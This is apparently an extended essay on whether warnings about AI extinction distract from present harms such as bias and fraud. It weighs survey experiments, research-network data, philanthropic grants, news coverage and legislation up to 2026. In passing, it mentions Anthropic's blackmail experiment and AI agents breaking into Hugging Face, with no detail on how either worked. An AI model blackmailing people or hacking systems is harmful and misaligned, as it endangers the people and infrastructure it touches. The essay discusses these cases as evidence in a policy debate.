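A finding of no change is informative only if the answers could have changed. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which some participants read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, and others read the same prediction for 2030 or 2060. Those who read that the threat was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was distant. Anil Menon, a professor who worked on the study, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". If moving a direct warning about jobs forward by decades barely affects worry about jobs, five headlines about extinction probably won't affect it either, and the lack of an effect would be weak evidence about whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms. However, ratings of present harms rose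 in Hoes and Gilardi's Study 1, so they were not completely fixed.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Zurich experiments, but later researchers have tried stronger warnings. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned 97 Americans without a computing background before and after they read long excerpts from three articles. One article surveyed catastrophic risks from AI, one covered Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and one described Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

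Afterward, participants had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make it safe. Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as a *Bayes factor*, which compares how probable the data are if opinions shifted with how probable they are if opinions stayed the same. For AI's effect on society, the data were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had shifted. For whether AI will match or replace human workers, the data were seven times as probable if opinions had stayed the same.

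So heavy exposure to the idea of catastrophe left expectations about jobs roughly unchanged. This is weak evidence against the claim that such warnings distract people from present harms, but the questions were about whether AI would equal doctors and teachers and whether people would prefer it to them, which is different from worrying about unemployment. Hou and colleagues did not ask about bias or fraud. They also had no comparison group for this part of the study, and they used different questions about safety testing before and after, so some of the drop in confidence may be due to the change in questions.

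The experiment is more useful for testing whether talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the machine sound responsible for what its makers do, as critics of the 2023 pause letter complained. After reading the alarming articles, participants held developers about as responsible for harm as before, although the evidence for no change was modest (a Bayes factor of about 3). The result for blaming the AI itself was inconclusive. Another 718 people read neutral descriptions of language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or plain terms. The wording made little difference to their answers, at least within a single session.

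*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* followed 89 people through a talk and discussion with Nate Soares, a co-author of the study. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. The study had no control group and included no questions about present harms, so it can't show whether extinction warnings distract from those harms. But it suggests that warnings most affect people who haven't heard them before.

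### Which warnings make people want to act

People can be very worried about a danger without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the European think tank Centre for Future Generations. They believe AI could cause human extinction and were looking for a way to build public pressure for regulation.

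On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a survey testing 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages each time. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas they could call all of them important if they rated them one at a time.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's claim that it was the weakest theme in every group is slightly exaggerated.

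Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that they can't connect to their own lives. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations on warnings about AI. The first looks doubtful on their own evidence, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better even though they also concern death on an enormous scale. The third fits the scores for jobs and children well.

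The scores are relative, so a respondent moved by all four messages still had to call one the least compelling. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the mental health average a good deal. Still, the test is decent evidence that extinction is a poor recruiting message for the general public, especially since the people behind it presumably hoped for the opposite result.

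This makes it less likely that talk of extinction draws many ordinary people away from campaigns about jobs or children. It can't show whether an extinction warning weakens those other messages, because the researchers did not give some respondents such a warning first and compare them with the rest.

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to begin with harms people already care about, such as chatbots that encourage suicide, and to push for audits, safety testing and liability that would also protect against a catastrophe. Concern about present harms would then help the people who fear extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that this plan could fail, for instance if politicians passed age limits for chatbots and did nothing more.

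In the summer of 2026 the messaging firm Engagious tried a similar sequence on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the script started with jobs, privacy and harm to children and moved on to catastrophe. In July the script cited Musk, Altman and Amodei to support its warnings of catastrophe, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the three men with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard. Many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed the larger dangers as scaremongering.

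The firm also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect. But the July groups supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which would be surprising if people had to choose one danger to care about.

### Repeated warnings and forced choices

Hoes and Gilardi measured people's opinions immediately after they read five headlines, whereas real audiences hear such warnings for years. Judging by its published figures, Study 3 could reliably detect a change of about 0.4 points in the rated impact of present harms, but would probably have missed a much smaller one. If each warning lowered the rating by only 0.02 points and the effect never wore off, fifty warnings would lower it by one point. An experiment with one session can't show whether effects accumulate in this way or disappear by the next morning.

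The control group is also a problem, because by 2024 its members had lived through a year of news about the pause letter and the statement on extinction. If those warnings had already drawn attention away from bias, they had done so in every group, and the experiment would have missed the effect. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and ideology, but that doesn't make them representative in other ways. They also ran the studies two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and a warning may work differently now that there is an incident to point to.

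A more basic difficulty is that ratings allow people to care more about one thing without caring less about another. A woman might rate her concern about biased software at 8 and about extinction at 5, then rate them 8 and 9 after reading headlines about extinction. Her ratings would show no distraction, but if she had one free evening to write to her representative, she might now write about extinction instead of bias. By distraction, critics mean this loss of time and effort for present harms. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the first two studies to rank the harms and gave them a petition to sign, but their published argument relies on the ratings. Since most people still considered present harms more likely after reading about extinction, probably few would have switched to acting on extinction, but that is a guess.

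A better experiment would combine the Zurich design with a forced choice. Researchers could send some people weekly articles about extinction and others weekly articles about unrelated news for several months, then have everyone divide $100 among charities that work on bias, fraud, extinction and matters unconnected with AI. A third group should read about present harms, to check that articles can change donations at all. If readers of extinction articles gave less to work on bias than readers of unrelated news did, the extinction articles would be distracting people from present harms. The articles might also draw money from the charities unconnected with AI, in which case work on extinction and work on present harms could both gain.

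Survey experiments on the public measure only the choices of individuals. They would not show that a foundation had moved its whole budget from work on AI bias to work on superintelligence if voters remained as worried about bias as before.

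## Competition for researchers, money, news coverage and law

A foundation with a fixed budget can give more to one programme only by giving less to another, however worried the public is about both. Researchers' time, newspaper space and parliamentary hours are also limited, though less strictly. Showing competition requires evidence that work on extinction risk got more of these resources and that work on present harms got less than it would have otherwise. Both could have grown by taking resources from subjects other than AI, or shrunk because governments and companies lost interest in caution.

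### Researchers

The best numbers on the two research communities come from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "power-seeking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

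Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if all its terms came from one list. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 that mixed the two. They classified each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together. *Homophily*, the share of co-author links that join two people of the same type, was 83.1%. It would have been about half if authors had chosen their partners at random, because the two groups are similar in size.

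The figure is lower within each community, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall figure can exceed both because a link between the communities lowers both of their percentages but is counted only once in the total. For every 1,000 links within safety, these percentages imply about 773 within ethics and 361 between the two, so 1,773 of 2,134 links, or 83.1%, are within a community.

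But that sum works only if every author belongs to one community or the other. The network covers people with at least two papers, and 51% of them had used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller seem to have left these people out or assigned them to a side. The 83.1% therefore describes how specialists behave, meaning people who used terms from only one list. Some of the 51% may not really work in both fields, since the safety terms include ordinary words such as "testing".

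Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration is a feature of the network as a whole. They also measured the share of pairs of researchers who can reach each other in five steps or fewer. The share was 16.9% for pairs from different communities, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But it was only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

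The separation is real but less dramatic than the headline figure, and it isn't evidence of competition. Heart surgeons rarely write papers with psychiatrists, but that takes nothing away from either group. Separation may even reduce competition for researchers. A sociologist who studies welfare software is not an obvious recruit for research on deceptive models, though a computer science student choosing a thesis could pick either subject.

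The nearly equal totals give no sign that one field drove out the other, but a six-year total could hide a recent shift. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears. Researchers' career moves would be better evidence. If many bias researchers had switched to safety after the warnings of 2023 and nobody had replaced them, the bias field would have lost people to safety research.

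Inside companies, researchers who work on bias and those who work on superintelligence have both lost ground to product development. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, as part of much larger job cuts. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team that was meant to work out how to control superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

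### Money

The two causes have mostly different private donors. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a critic's account, names three billionaires as the main funders of groups concerned with extinction: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who lost his fortune when his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. The best-known groups that work on bias and accountability rely more on old American foundations such as Ford and MacArthur.

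No complete tally sorts grants for both causes in the same way, but a few figures indicate the scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly Tallinn's money, gave $34 million in its 2025 round, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #134*, though some of that went to causes other than AI. In February 2025 Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. That October, ten foundations including Ford and MacArthur promised $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI. That averages $100 million a year, but the initiative also covers education and the arts, so only part of the money is for work on the harms that auditors and inquiries have found.

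These sums don't show which cause has more money, and they leave out what governments and AI companies spend. They do make it unlikely that extinction warnings simply took funding away from work on present harms. If they had, the effect should have begun to appear after the pause letter and the extinction statement of spring 2023. The table compares grants that three groups received before and after then, with each grant shown as an average per year. The Algorithmic Justice League is Joy Buolamwini's organisation, DAIR is Timnit Gebru's, and AI for the People works on race and technology.

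| Funder and recipient | Grant made in 2021 | Grant made in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.11 million a year | $0.44 million a year |
| Ford to DAIR | $0.33 million a year | $0.55 million a year |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.10 million a year | $0.18 million a year |

All three rates rose. But MacArthur gave DAIR $1 million for two years from 2021 and does not seem to have made it another grant by late 2023. Foundations also take months to decide, so some of the 2023 grants may reflect decisions they had nearly made before the warnings. In November 2023 ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, which is harder to explain by earlier decisions. The foundations may have been reacting to ChatGPT, and they might have given more if nobody had mentioned extinction. But Moskovitz's and Tallinn's donations did not reduce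 the money the Ford Foundation had to give.

Competition is more likely where the same funder could support either cause, as governments and individual donors can. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Palisade Research, which warns about loss of control and usually relies on grants, received several individual donations. One was for $40,000, according to *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times. The donor might otherwise have given the money to a group that fights wrongful arrests or to an unrelated charity, or kept it.

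### News coverage after the warnings of 2023

Data on public attention in 2023 don't fit a strong version of the distraction hypothesis either. Google searches for "AI ethics", copyright and algorithmic bias were higher after that spring's warnings than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings, but searches about autonomous weapons fell. Several critics of extinction talk, including Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, gained Twitter followers in sudden jumps around the time the warnings spread.

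Interest in AI as a whole was rising, however, so searches about present harms might have risen even faster without the warnings. A simple statistical model that accounts for general interest in AI gives mixed results. When searches about existential risk were one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually fluctuates) higher, searches about copyright were 0.3 standard deviations lower than the model would otherwise predict, and searches about AI ethics were 0.1 lower. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League were 0.3 higher, and for most other topics the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

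Copyright is the topic most likely to have lost attention. But the model assumes that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, and authors and artists were suing AI companies on their own timetable. Searches also measure readers' interest rather than news coverage.

Studies of news content suggest that extinction did not dominate coverage of AI's risks before 2026. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa by the kind of risk they discussed, and found that social, economic and environmental risks were the most common. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious users, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about social and environmental harm. In news from a wider set of 27 countries, existential risk ranked fifth out of six categories, behind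 risks to society, legal rights, online content and people's thinking.

### The Coxon episode

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity within this decade. A day later, his post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Lichtenberg compares this with two earlier resignations. Leike's post in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post, when he left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", had about 1 million in two days.

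Narayanan and Kapoor use the episode as evidence that the media cover extinction more than better-founded dangers. They write in AI as Normal Technology that the summer's attacks by AI agents had produced only "a smattering of headlines", orders of magnitude fewer than Coxon did. They think the reasons are easy to see. Hacks are in the news every day, and these did no known harm to ordinary people, while extinction frightens everyone. Safety researchers were also unusually eager to talk to journalists, and many people were shocked to learn that executives who thought AI might kill everyone were building it anyway.

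Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that Coxon got far more coverage than the attacks had, but how much more is a guess. They give no count of articles, and nobody else seems to have published one that tests the claim. The available numbers don't compare coverage of Coxon with coverage of the attacks. Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's, but that compares two resignations on one website. According to the Wall Street Journal article, Wikipedia's page on existential risk from AI had more than ten times its usual number of readers, but that compares interest in one topic at different times.

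The comparison shows which kind of danger attracts attention more easily, but even a hundredfold difference would not show that one story took coverage from the other. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, and the detailed report appeared in late August. Both received little coverage at first, but that was weeks before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have caused editors to ignore them.

After Coxon resigned, news outlets covered the attacks again. On 14 September, NBC's *Today* opened with the words "Doomsday warning!", and when the presenter asked a guest from The Atlantic how worried viewers should be, he explained the attack on Hugging Face. This example comes from Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a column that mocks the networks for panicking and so is unlikely to overstate how informative their coverage was. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* presented the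 summer's break-ins and Coxon's warning as a single story. Coxon also linked the two. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction and that the worst they could do was hack into things and damage infrastructure, and he called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot.

By September Americans were already angry about surveillance cameras, data centres and the threat to jobs, which may also have made them more receptive to his message. Lichtenberg reports that opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, and that local campaigns blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter. If this anger helped the extinction warning spread, some of the attention to extinction resulted from present harms, which a simple comparison of the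 two totals would miss.

Lichtenberg's other explanation is an *availability cascade*, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it more. The term comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so 110 million views are no reason to believe Coxon more than Sharma. It can also fill a week's news with one subject, which is how one AI risk would distract people from the other if that happened.

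Subjects unconnected to runaway AI, such as biased welfare software, are the most likely to have lost news coverage. Prospect complained that journalists wrote a lot about Coxon but hardly questioned where his claims came from. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter said only "Wow. Oh my god." After an interview like that, an editor may be less willing to run an item about housing benefit, but we would need to count stories to know.

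#### Counting articles properly

The count would have to use numbers of articles as well as shares. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and finds that some are gaining share while others decline. Shares add up to 100%, so one theme can't gain without another losing, even if editors print more about everything. Suppose a newspaper goes from 100 stories about AI a month to 200, and its stories about bias go from 20 to 30. The share for bias falls from 20% to 15%, even though the newspaper prints 50% more stories about it.

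It would also have to include subjects other than AI. Simon, in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that AI appeared in about 10% of coverage, far more than climate change did. Extra stories about AI may displace stories about the climate without reducing coverage of AI bias. But AI's share stayed steady, which could also mean that editors roughly limit how much they run about AI. In that case, more stories about extinction would leave less room for other stories about AI. Simon's figures fit either possibility, because they end before Coxon resigned and don't separate stories about extinction from stories about the risks of weak AI.

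### Law

Legislators have left a clearer record than editors. The table lists decisions on both kinds of risk and who gained from them.

| Date | Decision | Rules on present harms | Rules on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an order on AI | Gain | Gain |
| November 2023 | Britain holds a summit at Bletchley Park | Minor topic | Main topic |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Lose | Lose |
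| February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute | Lose | Mostly unaffected |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones duties for high-risk systems and bans AI-made intimate images | Lose time, gain a ban | Unaffected |
| August 2026 | The EU begins enforcing rules for general-purpose models | Some gain | Gain |
| September 2026 | California adopts laws on AI auditing and on dismissals decided by AI alone | Gain | May gain from audits |

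In four of the seven rows, both worries move in the same direction, or nearly so. Biden's order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and Trump revoked all of it on his first day back in office. He still treats the two worries as one. The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'* reports that in September 2026 he blamed the people who had warned about climate change for both predictions that AI will end the world and complaints about local data centres. Because he rejects both kinds of rule, their supporters have a reason to stick together.

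#### Bletchley and the British institute

The Bletchley summit gives the distraction hypothesis some support. Of its four round tables on risk, three covered subjects related to extinction and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. This division is reasonable, because one country can regulate its own welfare software but can't stop a dangerous model built elsewhere, though organisers would also give this explanation if they had simply considered bias less important.

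Extinction soon lost its place on the summit agenda. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the title no longer included the word "safety", and the American vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity instead. The time once given to extinction went to investment rather than to present harms. The New Delhi summit a year later also left "safety" out of its title.

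Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of researchers first published in full in January 2025. Roytburg and Miller cite it as an example of experts concentrating on control and neglecting bias, which is a little unfair, since the report has a section on bias.

The institute that Britain set up around the summit is a better case of displacement, because a single public body kept one concern and dropped the other. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Fear of extinction still does not explain the timing well, because the announcement came days after Vance's speech, when Britain wanted good relations with an American government that regarded work on bias as political meddling. Ministers probably dropped bias because work on it had powerful opponents.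 Research on catastrophic misuse survived because ministers could present it as national security, and supporters of the distraction hypothesis may fairly count that as an advantage that present harms lacked.

#### Europe's postponement

At first sight, the EU's decisions look even more like distraction. The part of its AI Act aimed at weak AI places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets benefits. These duties were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which include the most advanced ones, began on time.

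Industry pressure explains the delay better. In July 2025 more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. When the Commission proposed a delay that November, it noted that the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. Neither reason concerns superintelligence. Fear of extinction isn't needed to explain why the other rules weren't delayed either, since they affect a small number of developers, many of them American, and had formally applied since August 2025, while the high-risk duties would have fallen on thousands of European firms.

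The two parts of the Act also don't divide neatly between the two worries. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and only developers of the most powerful models have extra duties about severe risks. The same law that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The most likely cause of that ban is the Grok scandal, a documented harm involving millions of images. The ban followed within months, during a drive to deregulate.

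#### California and a federal bargain

In 2025 California passed laws on both catastrophic risks and the risks of weak AI, though its record seemed to give more weight to catastrophe. Governor Newsom signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have limited the use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, calling its requirements too broad. Business groups had lobbied hard against the bill. On the same day as the veto, he signed a law on companion chatbots.

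A law on dismissals by AI alone followed in September 2026, when extinction filled the news. This is hard to reconcile with a strong distraction effect, but it is a weak test of whether the Coxon episode distracted legislators. In election years the legislature normally must pass bills by the end of August, so members would have voted before Coxon resigned. The law on auditing is harder to attribute to one worry, since auditors can look for bias or dangerous abilities.

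A clearer conflict may come from Congress. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal bill under which outside auditors would judge whether a developer is doing enough about catastrophic risk. A congressional aide said that companies would have to do whatever the auditors considered necessary. But the bill would also override state bills for three years. If the override covered state protections for workers or for people judged by software, those groups would lose protections in exchange for greater safety from catastrophe.

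Even then, fear of extinction would be only part of the cause. AI companies have wanted relief from state laws for years, and they would have to accept strict rules on catastrophe to get it. The two explanations are hard to separate if talk of superintelligence can help companies shape regulation, as a column in ITWeb argues. To test that argument, investigators would need to know what lobbyists told legislators in private, as well as which laws passed.

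### What a convincing causal study would need

All of this evidence compares what happened with what someone thinks would have happened otherwise. A better study would estimate the second part. Coxon's resignation is a good opportunity, because its date had nothing to do with how much biased software was in use that week. Researchers could compare news outlets that covered him heavily with similar ones that barely mentioned him:

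**Effect = change in present-harm stories at heavy-coverage outlets − change at light-coverage outlets**

Suppose both groups ran 100 stories a week on bias, fraud and wrongful arrests before September, and afterwards the first group ran 90 and the second 105. The estimated effect is −10 − 5 = −15 stories a week. Without the second group, researchers would have missed the general rise and found a loss of only 10. If both groups had fallen to 90, researchers would have found no effect, and something other than Coxon would have caused the drop.

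The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. An outlet that favors frightening stories may cover Coxon heavily and neglect welfare software for the same reason. Researchers could check whether the groups had moved together in the preceding years, or they could use unrelated events that drew coverage away from the warnings. In 2007 the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied American aid after foreign disasters and found that a disaster was less likely to receive aid if it happened during the Olympics, when it got less coverage. Some extinction warnings must have come out on the day of an earthquake or a royal wedding and received little coverage. If present harms got more attention after those warnings than after ones that made the front page, that would be good evidence that extinction warnings distract from present harms.

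The study would need to cover subjects outside AI, to see where any extra attention came from. It would also need to run for at least a year, since an editor who drops a story about benefits in September may run it in November. The researchers should list the present harms in advance. Otherwise they could pick topics that gave the result they wanted, such as copyright to find distraction or the Algorithmic Justice League to avoid finding it.

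Studying money and law would require different records. A funder that supports both causes from one budget could open its files, so that researchers could see whether good applications on present harms began to be rejected when applications about extinction improved. For laws, researchers could count hours of committee time and ask staff what took the place of each bill that failed. With only a few dozen legislatures and a handful of major AI laws, statistics would not settle much, and researchers would have to rely mostly on minutes and interviews.
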